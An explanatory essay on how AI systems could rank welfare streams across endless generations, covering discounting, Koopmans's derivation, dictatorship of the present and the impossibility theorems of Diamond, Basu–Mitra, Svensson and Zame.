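# How AI systems should aggregate welfare across successive generations of humans and AI agents

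## Welfare streams and the conditions a ranking should meet

Aggregating welfare across generations is a problem in welfare economics, which compares states of society by how well people fare in them. Anyone whose decisions affect people living centuries apart needs a rule, stated or unstated, for weighing gains to early generations against losses to late ones. Economists have studied these rules formally since the 1920s, usually with an idealised social planner in mind. An artificial intelligence (AI) system whose actions have long-lasting consequences faces the same problem, though only a small literature has applied the economists' results to machines. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society and takes account of the welfare of everybody it affects, whatever its operator wants. If those affected include future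 people, a socially aligned system needs a rule for comparing generations.

Suppose an AI system manages a forest and must choose between two plans. Under the first, two generations take little wood while the trees grow, the next two fell at full capacity, and the forest dies out. On a welfare scale from 0 to 1, the first two generations each get 0.1, the next two each get 1, and every later generation gets 0. Under the second plan, each generation fells only what will grow back, and every generation gets 0.25, forever. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) gives these figures for a whole economy, without an AI manager.

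### Streams, orders and functions

Each plan produces a welfare stream, which is an endless list of numbers giving the welfare level of each generation. A generation includes everyone, human or AI, who lives in a given period (whether AI agents have any welfare is a separate question). The felling plan gives (0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) and the steady plan gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, …). These lists rest on strong assumptions. A level of 0.25 must represent the same welfare for the first generation as for the fiftieth. Lauwers also assumes that each generation lives for exactly one period and that the population stays constant, and he ignores how a generation divides its resources among its members.

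A social welfare order is a complete and transitive ranking of all streams. Completeness means that, for any two streams, the order ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A social welfare function assigns each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams.

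Every social welfare function yields an order, but not every order can be represented by a function. The standard example is the lexicographic order, which compares the first generation's welfare and moves to each later generation only if all the earlier ones are tied. It can be applied to any pair of streams, as Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021) observe in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, yet no real-valued function represents it. Such a function would have to give each possible welfare level of the first generation a separate interval of the number line, with room for all the levels of the second. But the number line cannot hold as many non-overlapping intervals as there are levels between 0 and 1. Software that compares plans in pairs can still use such an order, but software that maximises a quantity needs a function.

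### Equal treatment, sensitivity and the finite case

Finite anonymity, the basic condition of equal treatment, requires that a stream remain equally good when finitely many generations swap welfare levels. For example, (0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, …) and (0.4, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, …) are equally good, so the first generation gets no extra weight for coming first. The condition is too weak on its own, because a function that assigns the number 7 to every stream satisfies it. Dubey and colleagues remark that constant functions are of no use to a planner.

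Strong Pareto makes the ranking respond to a gain for even one generation. It ranks one stream above another if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, so (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, …) ranks above (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …).

If the number of generations is finite and known, the plain sum of their welfare meets both conditions. Reordering the terms doesn't change the sum, which gives anonymity, and raising one term while lowering none increases it, which gives strong Pareto. The ranking is also complete, because any two sums are either equal or one is larger. Lauwers lists other rules that meet the conditions, including leximin, which compares the worst-off generations first and moves to the next worst-off if they tie. With two generations, the sum ranks (0, 0.9) above (0.4, 0.4), and leximin ranks them the other way round. This difference reflects a real disagreement about inequality,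 in which either position is logically consistent.

Felling the forest yields a total of 2.2, while the steady plan yields 2.0 over eight generations and 2.25 over nine. An AI manager that added up welfare would therefore fell the forest if it knew that the eighth generation would be the last, but not if it knew that the ninth would be. With no last generation, the steady plan's total grows without limit, so it beats felling. But a third plan that gives every generation 0.3 instead of 0.25 also has an infinite total, so comparing totals cannot rank one above the other. The economist Frank Ramsey encountered this problem in 1928. He held that generations deserve equal treatment, but Lauwers reports that he still used a discount rate in some of his investigations, because many feasible paths can reach an infinite total.

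Theorists can model the future as endless without believing that humanity will last forever. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, use an endless list to represent a very large number of potential future people. Dubey and colleagues point out that economists now have to advise on policies whose planning horizon has no natural end, such as those on climate change, radioactive waste and polluted groundwater. A finite model would also have to name a last generation and give no weight to anyone after it, and in the forest example, moving that date by one generation is enough to change the decision. There is a further dispute about futures that will end at an unknown date.

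### Versions for an endless sequence

Anonymity takes only one form when there are finitely many generations, but an infinite stream allows a second. *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2026) defines strong anonymity as invariance under every permutation of the generations. Any rearrangement of a stream is then equally good, even one that moves infinitely many generations. Lauwers shows how demanding this is with two streams. One repeats a block of 99 generations at level 1 and a single generation at 0, and the other repeats a single generation at 1 and 99 at 0. Both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so some rearrangement turns the first stream into the second, and strong anonymity makes them equally good. Finite anonymity does not imply this, because finitely many swaps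 cannot turn one into the other.

Some sensitivity conditions are weaker than strong Pareto. Economists want them because strong Pareto conflicts with equal treatment when the sequence of generations is endless. This conflict is central to two surveys, *Intergenerational Equity* (Asheim, 2010) and *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024). Under weak Pareto, a stream is better if every generation gains. This puts (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, …) above (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …) but leaves open what to do when only one generation gains. Weak Pareto still excludes some natural rules, such as scoring each stream by the level its worst-off generations approach. That rule scores both (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …) and (0, 0, 0, 0, …) at 0, even though every generation has more in the first stream.

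Restricted dominance is weaker in a different way. It requires only that lowering the first generation's welfare make a stream of constant welfare worse. So (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, …) must rank below (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …), but the condition doesn't cover a loss to the first generation in a stream that was already uneven.

Most theorists of intergenerational equity want a ranking to avoid dictatorship of the present. A ranking has this property if, whenever it places one welfare stream strictly above another, there is a finite date after which no changes to the streams can alter that order. The date can vary with the pair of streams. Every discounted sum has this property. For example, suppose a rule adds up welfare but multiplies its weight by a discount factor of 0.9 for each period of delay (a discount factor always lies between 0 and 1). This rule ranks a stream of 0.6 forever above a stream of 0.5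 forever. The first stream still ranks higher if everyone after the 23rd generation is cut to 0 in the first stream and raised to 1 in the second.

### Conditions on the passage of time

The remaining conditions concern what happens to a ranking as time goes by. Consider these two streams, which agree in the first generation and from the fourth onwards:

x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, …)

y = (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, …)

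Suppose that x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, …) ranks above y = (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4, …) today. Stationarity means that if two streams begin with the same welfare level, removing that level and moving every later one a period earlier does not change their ranking. Today's ranking must therefore also place (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, …) above (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, …). Time consistency means that a plan that ranks best today still ranks best when its later steps fall due. The second generation, with the 0.5 already in the past, must therefore rank 0.2 now and 0.9 next above 0.6 now and 0.3 next. Time invariance means that the same rule applies at every date to the future as seen from that date. If the rule ranks (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, …) above (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, …) today, then in a century it must give the same ranking to streams with those levels that start then.

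Any two of these conditions imply the third. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proves it for single payments at given dates, and Asheim and colleagues state it for whole streams. The reasoning takes three comparisons of x and y:

- A: today's ranking of the full streams;
- B: today's ranking of what remains without the first level, as if the remainders began today;
- C: the next generation's ranking of those remainders.

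Stationarity makes A agree with B, time invariance makes B agree with C, and time consistency makes A agree with C. If any two of these agreements hold, so does the third.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which an agent that adds up values with different discount factors fails to follow its own plan. Each day the agent chooses between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00 in total, while playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. It doesn't plan to play tomorrow as well, because that would add 0.25 from play but lose 0.27 from work. But when tomorrow comes, the agent discounts from that day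 instead, so play is again worth 0.5 against 0.3 for work, and it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is worth 1.00, a third of the value of working every day.

The rule is time-invariant but not stationary, so it cannot be time-consistent. The agent could become time-consistent by keeping the first day's valuations, 0.25 for playing on the second day and 0.27 for working. It would then work as planned, but it would no longer be time-invariant. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that economists often conflate the three properties and overlook this option. Its drawback, which Asheim and colleagues stress, is that the ranking no longer depends on the future alone.

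Stationarity has little appeal of its own. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive force in time consistency but none in stationarity, and it is hard to see why moving everyone's welfare forward by a period should never matter. But by the result about the three conditions, anyone who wants both time consistency and time invariance must also accept stationarity.

### Welfare and preferences

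The agent in the work-and-play example combined two ways of valuing the whole future. One could combine the preferences of different generations in the same way, but this differs from ranking welfare streams. In the forest example, the third generation gets 1 from the felling plan and 0.25 from the steady plan, so a rule that aggregates welfare counts a gain of 0.75 in favour of felling. But members of that generation may care about their descendants and want the forest to survive. If so, a rule that aggregates preferences would count them in favour of the steady plan, because it starts from what each generation wants for all generations, as Pitis describes.

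Aggregating welfare requires welfare levels that can be compared across generations. Aggregating preferences requires each generation's ranking of entire streams, and any impatience or selfishness in those rankings carries over into the collective ranking. Strong Pareto also means something different in each case. For welfare, it ranks one plan above another if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off. For preferences, it ranks one plan above another if at least one generation prefers it and none objects, so a plan can satisfy one version of the condition but not the other.

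### The discount factor as a technical setting

Reinforcement learning is a method of building AI systems that learn from rewards. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. In the standard set-up the reward is Markovian: it depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Training then searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected value of

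r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and γ the discount factor. Pitis treats γ as part of the definition of the task, but also lists work that uses discounting as an aid to optimisation or to keep what the agent learns from fitting its training data too closely. A designer may thus choose γ for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics.

If the reward at each step is the welfare of one generation in the forest, a discount factor γ of 0.7 gives the felling plan a score of 1.003 and the steady plan 0.833, so an agent choosing between these two plans fells the trees. With γ at 0.9, the scores are 1.729 and 2.5, and the agent chooses the steady plan. The effect of γ also depends on the length of a step. If each step lasts a year, even a γ of 0.99, which weights consecutive steps almost equally, gives welfare 300 years away about 5 percent of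 the weight of welfare today.

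## Discounting later generations at a constant rate

The discounted total that a reinforcement-learning agent maximises has the same form as the rule economists use most often to judge long-term policy. They call the rule discounted utilitarianism. It gives a welfare stream x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) the value

W(x) = u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

where γ is the discount factor and u is an increasing function that turns welfare levels into numbers. If u is linear, a gain of 0.1 has the same value whether it goes to a badly-off or a well-off generation. If u flattens out at higher levels, the gain is worth more when a badly-off generation gets it. The factor γ works differently: it lowers a generation's weight because of its date alone, however well or badly off that generation is.

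With γ at 0.99, welfare 100 generations from now has about 0.37 of the weight of welfare today, and welfare 1,000 generations from now has about 0.00004. Because the weights shrink geometrically, all generations after the first 100 together have about 37 percent of the total weight, and the infinitely many generations after the first 1,000 together have about 0.004 percent.

Economists often state a discount rate instead of a factor. A rate of 2 percent a year corresponds to a yearly factor of 1/1.02. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) calculate in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* that, at this rate, a life beginning 35 years from now has half the value of an otherwise identical life beginning today.

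### How Koopmans derived discounting

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans proved that certain conditions on a ranking of endless consumption programmes imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. He therefore did not need to assume that earlier welfare matters more. Three of the conditions are the most important. Continuity means that small changes in a programme's consumption levels cause only small changes in its value. Sensitivity means that consumption in the first period can affect the programme's value, and strong Pareto is a more demanding version of it. The third condition is stationarity.

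None of these looks like a bias towards the present, and sensitivity has an ethical purpose. The HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* describes a planner who could improve every later generation's life by starving the first. The first generation's loss may look negligible against infinitely many gains, but sensitivity prevents the planner from ignoring it.

The conditions lead to discounting by way of a recursion, which Asheim and colleagues derive for welfare streams. Suppose that a social welfare function W is continuous and satisfies strong Pareto and stationarity. Choose its scale so that a stream with the level c forever has the value c. Now take any stream x, and let x′ be what remains of it without the first generation. If x′ has the value b, then x′ is exactly as good as b forever. Put x₁ in front of both. By stationarity they remain equally good, so x is as good as (x₁, b,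 b, …). The value of x therefore depends on only two numbers, the first generation's welfare and the value of the rest:

W(x) = g(x₁, W(x′))

The function g increases with each of the two numbers. If they are equal, it returns that number, and otherwise it returns something strictly between them. A first generation at 0.4 thus pulls the value of the whole stream towards 0.4, whether the rest is worth more or less than that. For a discounted sum with linear u, rescaled in the same way, g(x₁, b) is (1 − γ)x₁ + γb.

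Impatience follows from the recursion. Let a be a lower level than b, and compare the stream (a, b, b, b, …), where the bad period comes first, with (b, a, b, b, …), where it comes second. Suppose the first stream were at least as good as the second. By stationarity, putting another b in front of both would not change the ranking, so postponing the bad period from second place to third would not help, nor would any later postponement. But each b in front pulls the value closer to b, so as the bad period recedes, the value approaches that of a stream with no bad period. The first stream would then be at least as good as a stream with no bad period, which contradicts strong Pareto. Postponing the bad period must therefore make the stream better, so the ranking violates finite anonymity.

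Koopmans needed a further condition, called separability of the present, to get from the recursion to a discounted sum. It requires that the trade-off between the first two generations not depend on what later generations get. With stationarity, the same holds for every pair of neighbouring generations, and the ranking must take the form of a sum u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …, with one function for each generation. Stationarity also means that moving everyone forward by a period must not change the ranking, so a sum using u₂, u₃, … must rank streams in the same way as one using u₁, u₂, …. This is possible only if, apart from added constants, each function is the same multiple γ of the one before. Since (b, a, b, …) ranks above (a, b, b, …), u₁(b) + γu₁(a) must exceed u₁(a) + γu₁(b), so γ must be less than 1.

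Koopmans' original proof had technical flaws. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) points out that he never stated which programmes his ranking covered, and that his conditions unintentionally required utility to be bounded. The paper's corrected theorem keeps the main conditions and shows that they determine a single discount factor. The flaws matter little where welfare lies between 0 and 1, since a continuous u is then bounded anyway.

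Separability is more open to dispute. Whether the first generation should give something up for the second may reasonably depend on whether both are richer or poorer than everyone after them. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, single out this condition as the ethically questionable one. They propose that a sacrifice by the present generation cannot make a stream worse if it gives all later generations the same gain and still leaves the present generation better off than them. A discounted sum can violate this. With linear u and γ at 0.9, the sum falls if the first generation's welfare is cut from 1 to 0.6 to raise every later generation's from 0.10 to 0.14.

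In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) gave a separate argument for keeping the rate constant, although he opposed discounting. He imagined people who applied a higher rate to the first fifty years than to later ones. They would compare welfare in 2000 with welfare in 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would make the same comparison at the higher rate. Successive generations with the same preferences can agree on a plan only if the rate is constant.

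### The argument from excessive saving

Another defence of discounting is that equal weight would demand too much sacrifice from earlier generations. Chichilnisky and colleagues quote an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Output is perishable and the same in every period, and only the first generation can invest. Each unit it invests produces a small return in every later period, forever. Without discounting, the endless returns outweigh any finite loss, so the first generation should invest more at any level short of its entire income. Arrow thought it morally unacceptable to demand such high savings of any generation.

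Ramsey's own calculation gave a less extreme but still startling result. He assumed that utility has a maximum, which he called bliss, and asked how fast a society should save to approach it. In his illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. Spending the other £200 gives it a utility of 3, which is 5 below bliss at 8. If it saved a pound less, it would delay its progress towards bliss by 1/300 of a year and so lose 5/300, or 1/60, of a unit of utility. Spending that pound would add the same amount, so the family has no reason to save more or less.

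The economist Partha Dasgupta, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), gives a formula for a simple economy in which capital earns a constant return r. The best share of output to save is

(r − ρ) / (θr)

where ρ is the discount rate on welfare, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With θ at 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of a further unit. Dasgupta sets r at 5 percent and takes ρ and θ from three studies of climate change, by William Cline, William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern. The last column follows from the others.

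| Values from | ρ | θ | Share saved | Growth of consumption, g | θg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 67% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 40% | 2.0% | 2% |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 98% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Dasgupta calls the 98 percent outlandish, especially because the formula gives the same figure however poor the society is at the start. But Cline's values include no discounting and still give a much lower figure, because a higher θ gives more protection to the early generations, who are the poorest. With ρ at zero and θ at 4, the share falls to 25 percent. So in an economy like this, the saving argument supports a stronger concern for equality at least as much as it supports discounting. The model also leaves out technical progress, which would make later people richer without any saving.

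Arrow's example is harder to answer in this way. However quickly extra consumption loses value, an endless series of equal gains still adds up to more than any finite loss. But the example depends on a return that never ends and a chance to invest that only one generation has.

### Discounting goods because later people are richer

The table also separates two kinds of discounting that are easy to confuse. If people in a century are much richer, an extra tonne of grain will do less for each of them than it would do for people today. A planner can therefore discount future grain without discounting anyone's welfare. The rate for goods is approximately

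ρ + θg

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. In Dasgupta's model, the rate for goods comes to 5 percent with all three sets of values. With Cline's, the whole 5 percent comes from the greater wealth of later people. With Nordhaus's, 3 of the 5 points come from their later date.

Chichilnisky and colleagues regard the discount for wealth as uncontroversial in principle, but warn against treating it as fixed. If climate change made later generations poorer, g would be negative, and a tonne of grain could be worth more later than now. An AI system that used one market interest rate for every possible future would fail to account for this. If the values it is discounting are already welfare levels, a further discount for later people's wealth would count that wealth twice.

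### Ramsey's objection and the replies to it

Ramsey accepted the discount for wealth but rejected the discount on welfare. He wrote that giving less weight to later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible" and comes from a weak imagination. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already argued that, from a universal point of view, when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. The economist Arthur Pigou attributed the preference for earlier enjoyments to a defect in our "telescopic faculty", and Roy Harrod, also an economist, called pure time preference a polite name for "rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Dasgupta reports that philosophers, among them Derek Parfit, have mostly sided with Ramsey, while economists have mostly favoured a positive discount rate on welfare.

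If two lives differ only in their dates of birth, discounting welfare gives less weight to the later one. Chichilnisky and colleagues compare this to discrimination by date of birth. When people are impatient about their own futures, the same person gets the benefit and bears the loss, so their impatience gives no reason to take from one person and give to another who was born earlier. Market interest rates don't give a reason either, because they reflect what people choose in imperfect markets, not what anyone owes to later generations.

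One reply is that people may favour those who are close to them. Most of us think that parents may do more for their own children than for strangers, and a generation might claim the same freedom towards its children and grandchildren. This could justify some unequal weights, but it fits a constant factor poorly. Family ties weaken after a few generations, whereas a factor of 0.99 still gives the 200th generation about 2.7 times the weight of the 300th, although both are strangers to us. An AI system has no grandchildren. It could adopt the partiality of the people it works for, but a socially aligned system takes account of everybody it affects.

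Koopmans's result is a more formal reply. If continuity, strong Pareto and stationarity are all reasonable, then so is impatience, despite Ramsey's objection. But someone who is sure that dates don't matter can instead conclude that one of the conditions is wrong, and stationarity is the obvious candidate. Chichilnisky and colleagues add that Koopmans set out to study the impatience of a single consumer, and gave that consumer an endless future only to avoid the complications of ageing. The work did begin that way, but Koopmans later applied it to generations himself. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans (1965) considered a planner who would value an extra unit of consumption equally in any future decade. He cited his earlier result as an obstacle, because no utility function that covers all consumption paths can combine this neutrality with the other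 conditions.

Dasgupta's reply is based on what an economy can produce. A unit of output saved today yields more than a unit later, so early generations can do a great deal for later ones, who can do nothing for them in return. Maximizing an undiscounted sum of welfare may therefore require large sacrifices from early generations, and discounting reduces this imbalance. But Dasgupta also describes an economy that runs on an exhaustible resource, where the conclusion is reversed. With any positive discount rate on welfare, the best plan there lets consumption fall to zero in the long run, while without discounting it can rise indefinitely. Koopmans advised testing ethical assumptions on several possible economies before settling on any. That seems sensible, and it means that a single model can't justify either a zero or a positive rate.

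Before his paper appeared, Ramsey had spoken more favourably of discounting in an after-dinner talk to a private society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favour the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk concerned Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper a rate for public decisions, which would make the two consistent. Ramsey's objection also does not rule out a discount for the risk of extinction, because such a discount reflects doubt about whether later people will exist rather than a lower value for their welfare.

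### Dictatorship of the present

Critics can also object to discounting without relying on the intuition that dates don't matter. Every discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present, and Asheim and colleagues show that Koopmans's main conditions make such a dictatorship hard to avoid. Their Observation 1 concerns two constant welfare levels, a and a higher level b. If W is again continuous and satisfies strong Pareto and stationarity, there is a finite number of periods for which W ranks b followed by nothing above a followed by perfect welfare forever, where a and b each last for that number of periods.

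The proof uses the recursion, here with a = 0.4. A stream of perfect welfare has the value 1, and each generation at 0.4 added to the front lowers that value towards 0.4. The value cannot converge to a higher number c, because continuity would then require g(0.4, c) to equal c, whereas g always returns something strictly between two different numbers. It therefore converges to 0.4. By the same reasoning, the value of a stream of zeros rises towards 0.6 as generations at 0.6 are added to the front. After some finite number of additions to both streams, the second must have a higher value than the first.

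With linear utility one can calculate when this happens. If the first phase lasts T periods, the rescaled discounted sums are

0.6 then nothing: 0.6(1 − γᵀ)

0.4 then perfect welfare: 0.4(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

The first is larger once γᵀ is below 1/6, which takes 18 periods at a discount factor of 0.9 and 179 at 0.99. A factor of 0.999 extends the first phase to 1,791 periods, but the ranking still reverses. A planner who followed the rule would accept endless destitution after the first phase in return for 0.2 more welfare per generation during it.

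Proposition 1 extends the result to all converging streams, those whose welfare levels approach a limit. Suppose that y ranks above x. If we keep the first t generations of x and give all later ones perfect welfare, the value of the altered stream falls towards that of x as t grows, because the long run of generations near the limit dampens the effect of later ones. If we keep the first t generations of y and give all later ones nothing, the value of that stream rises towards that of y. Once t is large enough that each change shifts a stream's value by less than half the original gap between x and y, the altered y still ranks above the altered x, even with perfect welfare for all later generations in x and none in y.

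In the forest example, an AI manager with linear utility and a discount factor of 0.7 would fell the trees even if the steady plan gave perfect welfare to every generation after the eighth, although felling leaves those generations with nothing.

The proposition does not use separability, so rejecting Koopmans's last step, and with it the discounted sum, does not avoid dictatorship of the present as long as the other conditions remain. Weakening strong Pareto or stationarity allows rules that protect the far future. Dropping continuity does too, but Asheim and colleagues' examples are unattractive. One of them adds a bonus of 1/2 to a discounted sum if no generation falls below 0.5, so a tiny shortfall in a single remote generation could remove the entire bonus. Nobody has settled whether continuity, strong Pareto and stationarity also force dictatorship of the present on streams that never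 converge, such as those that alternate forever between good and bad periods.

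## Equal weight for every generation and the theorems against it

Discounting violates finite anonymity, so a planner who objects to discounting can start from that condition. Sidgwick and Ramsey's arguments against discounting are also the ethical case for finite anonymity. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, finds similar arguments in the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who was not a utilitarian. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond formalised equal treatment as indifference to swapping any two generations. Repeated swaps can produce any rearrangement of finitely many generations, so for a transitive ranking Diamond's condition is equivalent to finite anonymity.

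Zame points out that the same mathematics describes a single, perfectly patient agent, who prefers higher payoffs but doesn't mind in what order any finite number of them arrive. The theorems below therefore also apply to an AI agent that doesn't discount its own endless stream of rewards.

Summing welfare across finitely many generations treats everyone equally and counts every gain. With infinitely many generations, it is hard or impossible to do both, depending on what else the planner requires. Chichilnisky and colleagues report that Arrow accepted, perhaps reluctantly, Koopmans's argument against equal treatment.

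### Moving infinitely many generations

Strong anonymity conflicts with strong Pareto straight away. Take

x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

y = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

The second generation has 1 in y and 0 in x, and nobody else's welfare differs, so strong Pareto ranks y above x. But y is a rearrangement of x in which the 1 in third place moves to second, the 1 in fifth to third, the 1 in seventh to fifth, and so on, while every 0 moves two places later. Each level in x then fills exactly one place in y, so strong anonymity makes the two streams equally good.

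The argument doesn't assume that the ranking is complete or continuous, or that a function represents it. Counting only gains for infinitely many generations doesn't help either. If every second 0 in x becomes a 1, infinitely many generations gain, but the result, (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, …), is still a rearrangement of x.

Finite anonymity avoids this contradiction. If we count the 1s from the first generation through the second or any later one, y has one more than x. Finitely many swaps can't change either count once we are past the last generation they move, so they can't turn x into y. The remaining theorems therefore use finite anonymity.

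### Diamond's theorem: adding continuity

Diamond proved that finite anonymity and strong Pareto still conflict if a complete ranking must also be continuous. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) states the theorem for welfare levels between 0 and 1. The paper measures the distance between two streams by the largest gap between them at any date, so two streams are close if no generation fares very differently in one than in the other.

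A single stream is enough to show the conflict. Let y start at 0 and then run through 1 and all the fractions between 0 and 1:

y = (0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, …)

Let x be the same as stream y, but with the first generation raised from 0 to 1. Strong Pareto ranks x above y. The later generations in y include ten with the levels 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. Suppose we rearrange the levels in y so that the first generation gets 1.0, the generation that had 1.0 gets 0.9, and so on, until the generation that had 0.1 gets 0. By finite anonymity, the new stream is exactly as good as y. Yet it differs from x only in that ten generations are each 0.1 lower.

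A chain of a hundred generations reduces the gaps to 0.01, and a chain of a thousand to 0.001, so streams exactly as good as y come as close to x as we like. If the ranking is continuous, x can't be better than y, which contradicts strong Pareto.

How much the theorem should worry a planner depends on this measure of distance. However long the chain, the losses along it add up to 1, as much as the first generation gains. Under a measure based only on the largest gap, a thousand losses of 0.001 count as almost nothing, but they would matter to someone who adds up welfare. Dubey and colleagues quote the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson's observation that continuity in this setting "reflects a value judgment". A planner could reasonably do without continuity.

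### Basu and Mitra's theorem: no function at all

The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no social welfare function, continuous or not, satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. The proof requires only two possible welfare levels, so an AI system can't avoid the theorem by grading each generation's life simply as good or bad.

The proof assigns each generation a fraction between 0 and 1, leaving no fraction out. For every real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which a generation has welfare 1 if its fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let z(r) be the same stream, except that the first generation with welfare 0 now has welfare 1. The table gives the first seven generations of some of these streams.

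| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z(0.4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x(0.7) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that a function W satisfies both conditions. By strong Pareto, W gives z(r) a higher number than x(r), so the two numbers enclose an interval. Now take a number s larger than r. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so x(s) has infinitely many ones that x(r) lacks, and the single extra 1 in z(r) cannot make up for them. There are two cases:

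- The generation with the extra 1 also has 1 in x(s), as when r is 0.4 and s is 0.7. Then nobody is worse off in x(s) than in z(r) and many are better off, so x(s) ranks higher.
- That generation has 0 in x(s), as when s is 0.45. Then swap its 1 with the 0 of a generation whose fraction is at least r but below s, here the seventh. By finite anonymity the swapped stream is as good as z(r), and by strong Pareto x(s) ranks above it.

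Either way, the interval for s begins above the end of the interval for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 thus has an interval, and no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains a fraction that lies in no other. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so W cannot exist. For the same reason, no real-valued function can represent the lexicographic order.

Dubey and colleagues show that the same impossibility holds under a slightly weaker version of strong Pareto, in which the ranking must respond only to gains for a very large set of generations. In their proof nobody loses, and the share of gainers among the first n generations repeatedly returns to nearly 100 percent as n grows. They also report another theorem by Basu and Mitra, which shows that no function can satisfy both finite anonymity and even weak Pareto if welfare can take any value from 0 to 1. If welfare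 has only finitely many levels, a function can satisfy finite anonymity together with some of the weaker Pareto conditions.

### Svensson's theorem: an order without numbers

Streams can be ranked without assigning each one a number, and Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete order satisfying finite anonymity and strong Pareto exists. The proof, which Zame sketches, starts from a partial ranking that places one stream above another if some rearrangement of finitely many generations of the first leaves everyone at least as well off as in the second and someone better off. For example, (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, …) ranks above (0.1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, …), because swapping its first two levels gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, …).

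This ranking leaves many pairs open, including the pair (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). A 1930 lemma by Edward Szpilrajn shows that every partial ranking of this kind can be extended to a complete one that agrees with it on every pair it already ranks. Any one open pair can be settled either way, along with whatever follows by transitivity, but there are too many pairs to list, so nobody could settle them all one after another. The lemma therefore relies on the axiom of choice, under which any family of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can give a rule for picking.

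In 2003 the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that nobody could explicitly describe an order that satisfies finite anonymity and even weak Pareto without using the axiom of choice or something like it. Zame and Lauwers each confirmed the conjecture in different ways.

### Why nobody can write the order down

Zame's proof uses probability and is easiest to follow with two welfare levels and strong Pareto. Suppose separate flips of a fair coin set each generation's welfare to 0 or 1 in two streams, x and y, and that the event "x ranks above y" has a well-defined probability. Swapping finitely many generations in either stream doesn't affect this event, so its probability must be 0 or 1 by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law. Because x and y are generated in the same way, "y ranks above x" has the same probability. The two events can't both be certain, so both have probability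 0, and two random streams are almost certainly equally good.

Some fixed stream z is then as good as almost every random stream. If we draw a random stream and reverse only the first generation's level, the altered stream is just as random as the original, so both are almost certainly as good as z, and hence as good as each other. But they differ only in the first generation's welfare, so strong Pareto ranks one above the other. The event therefore cannot have a well-defined probability. Mathematicians call such an order non-measurable.

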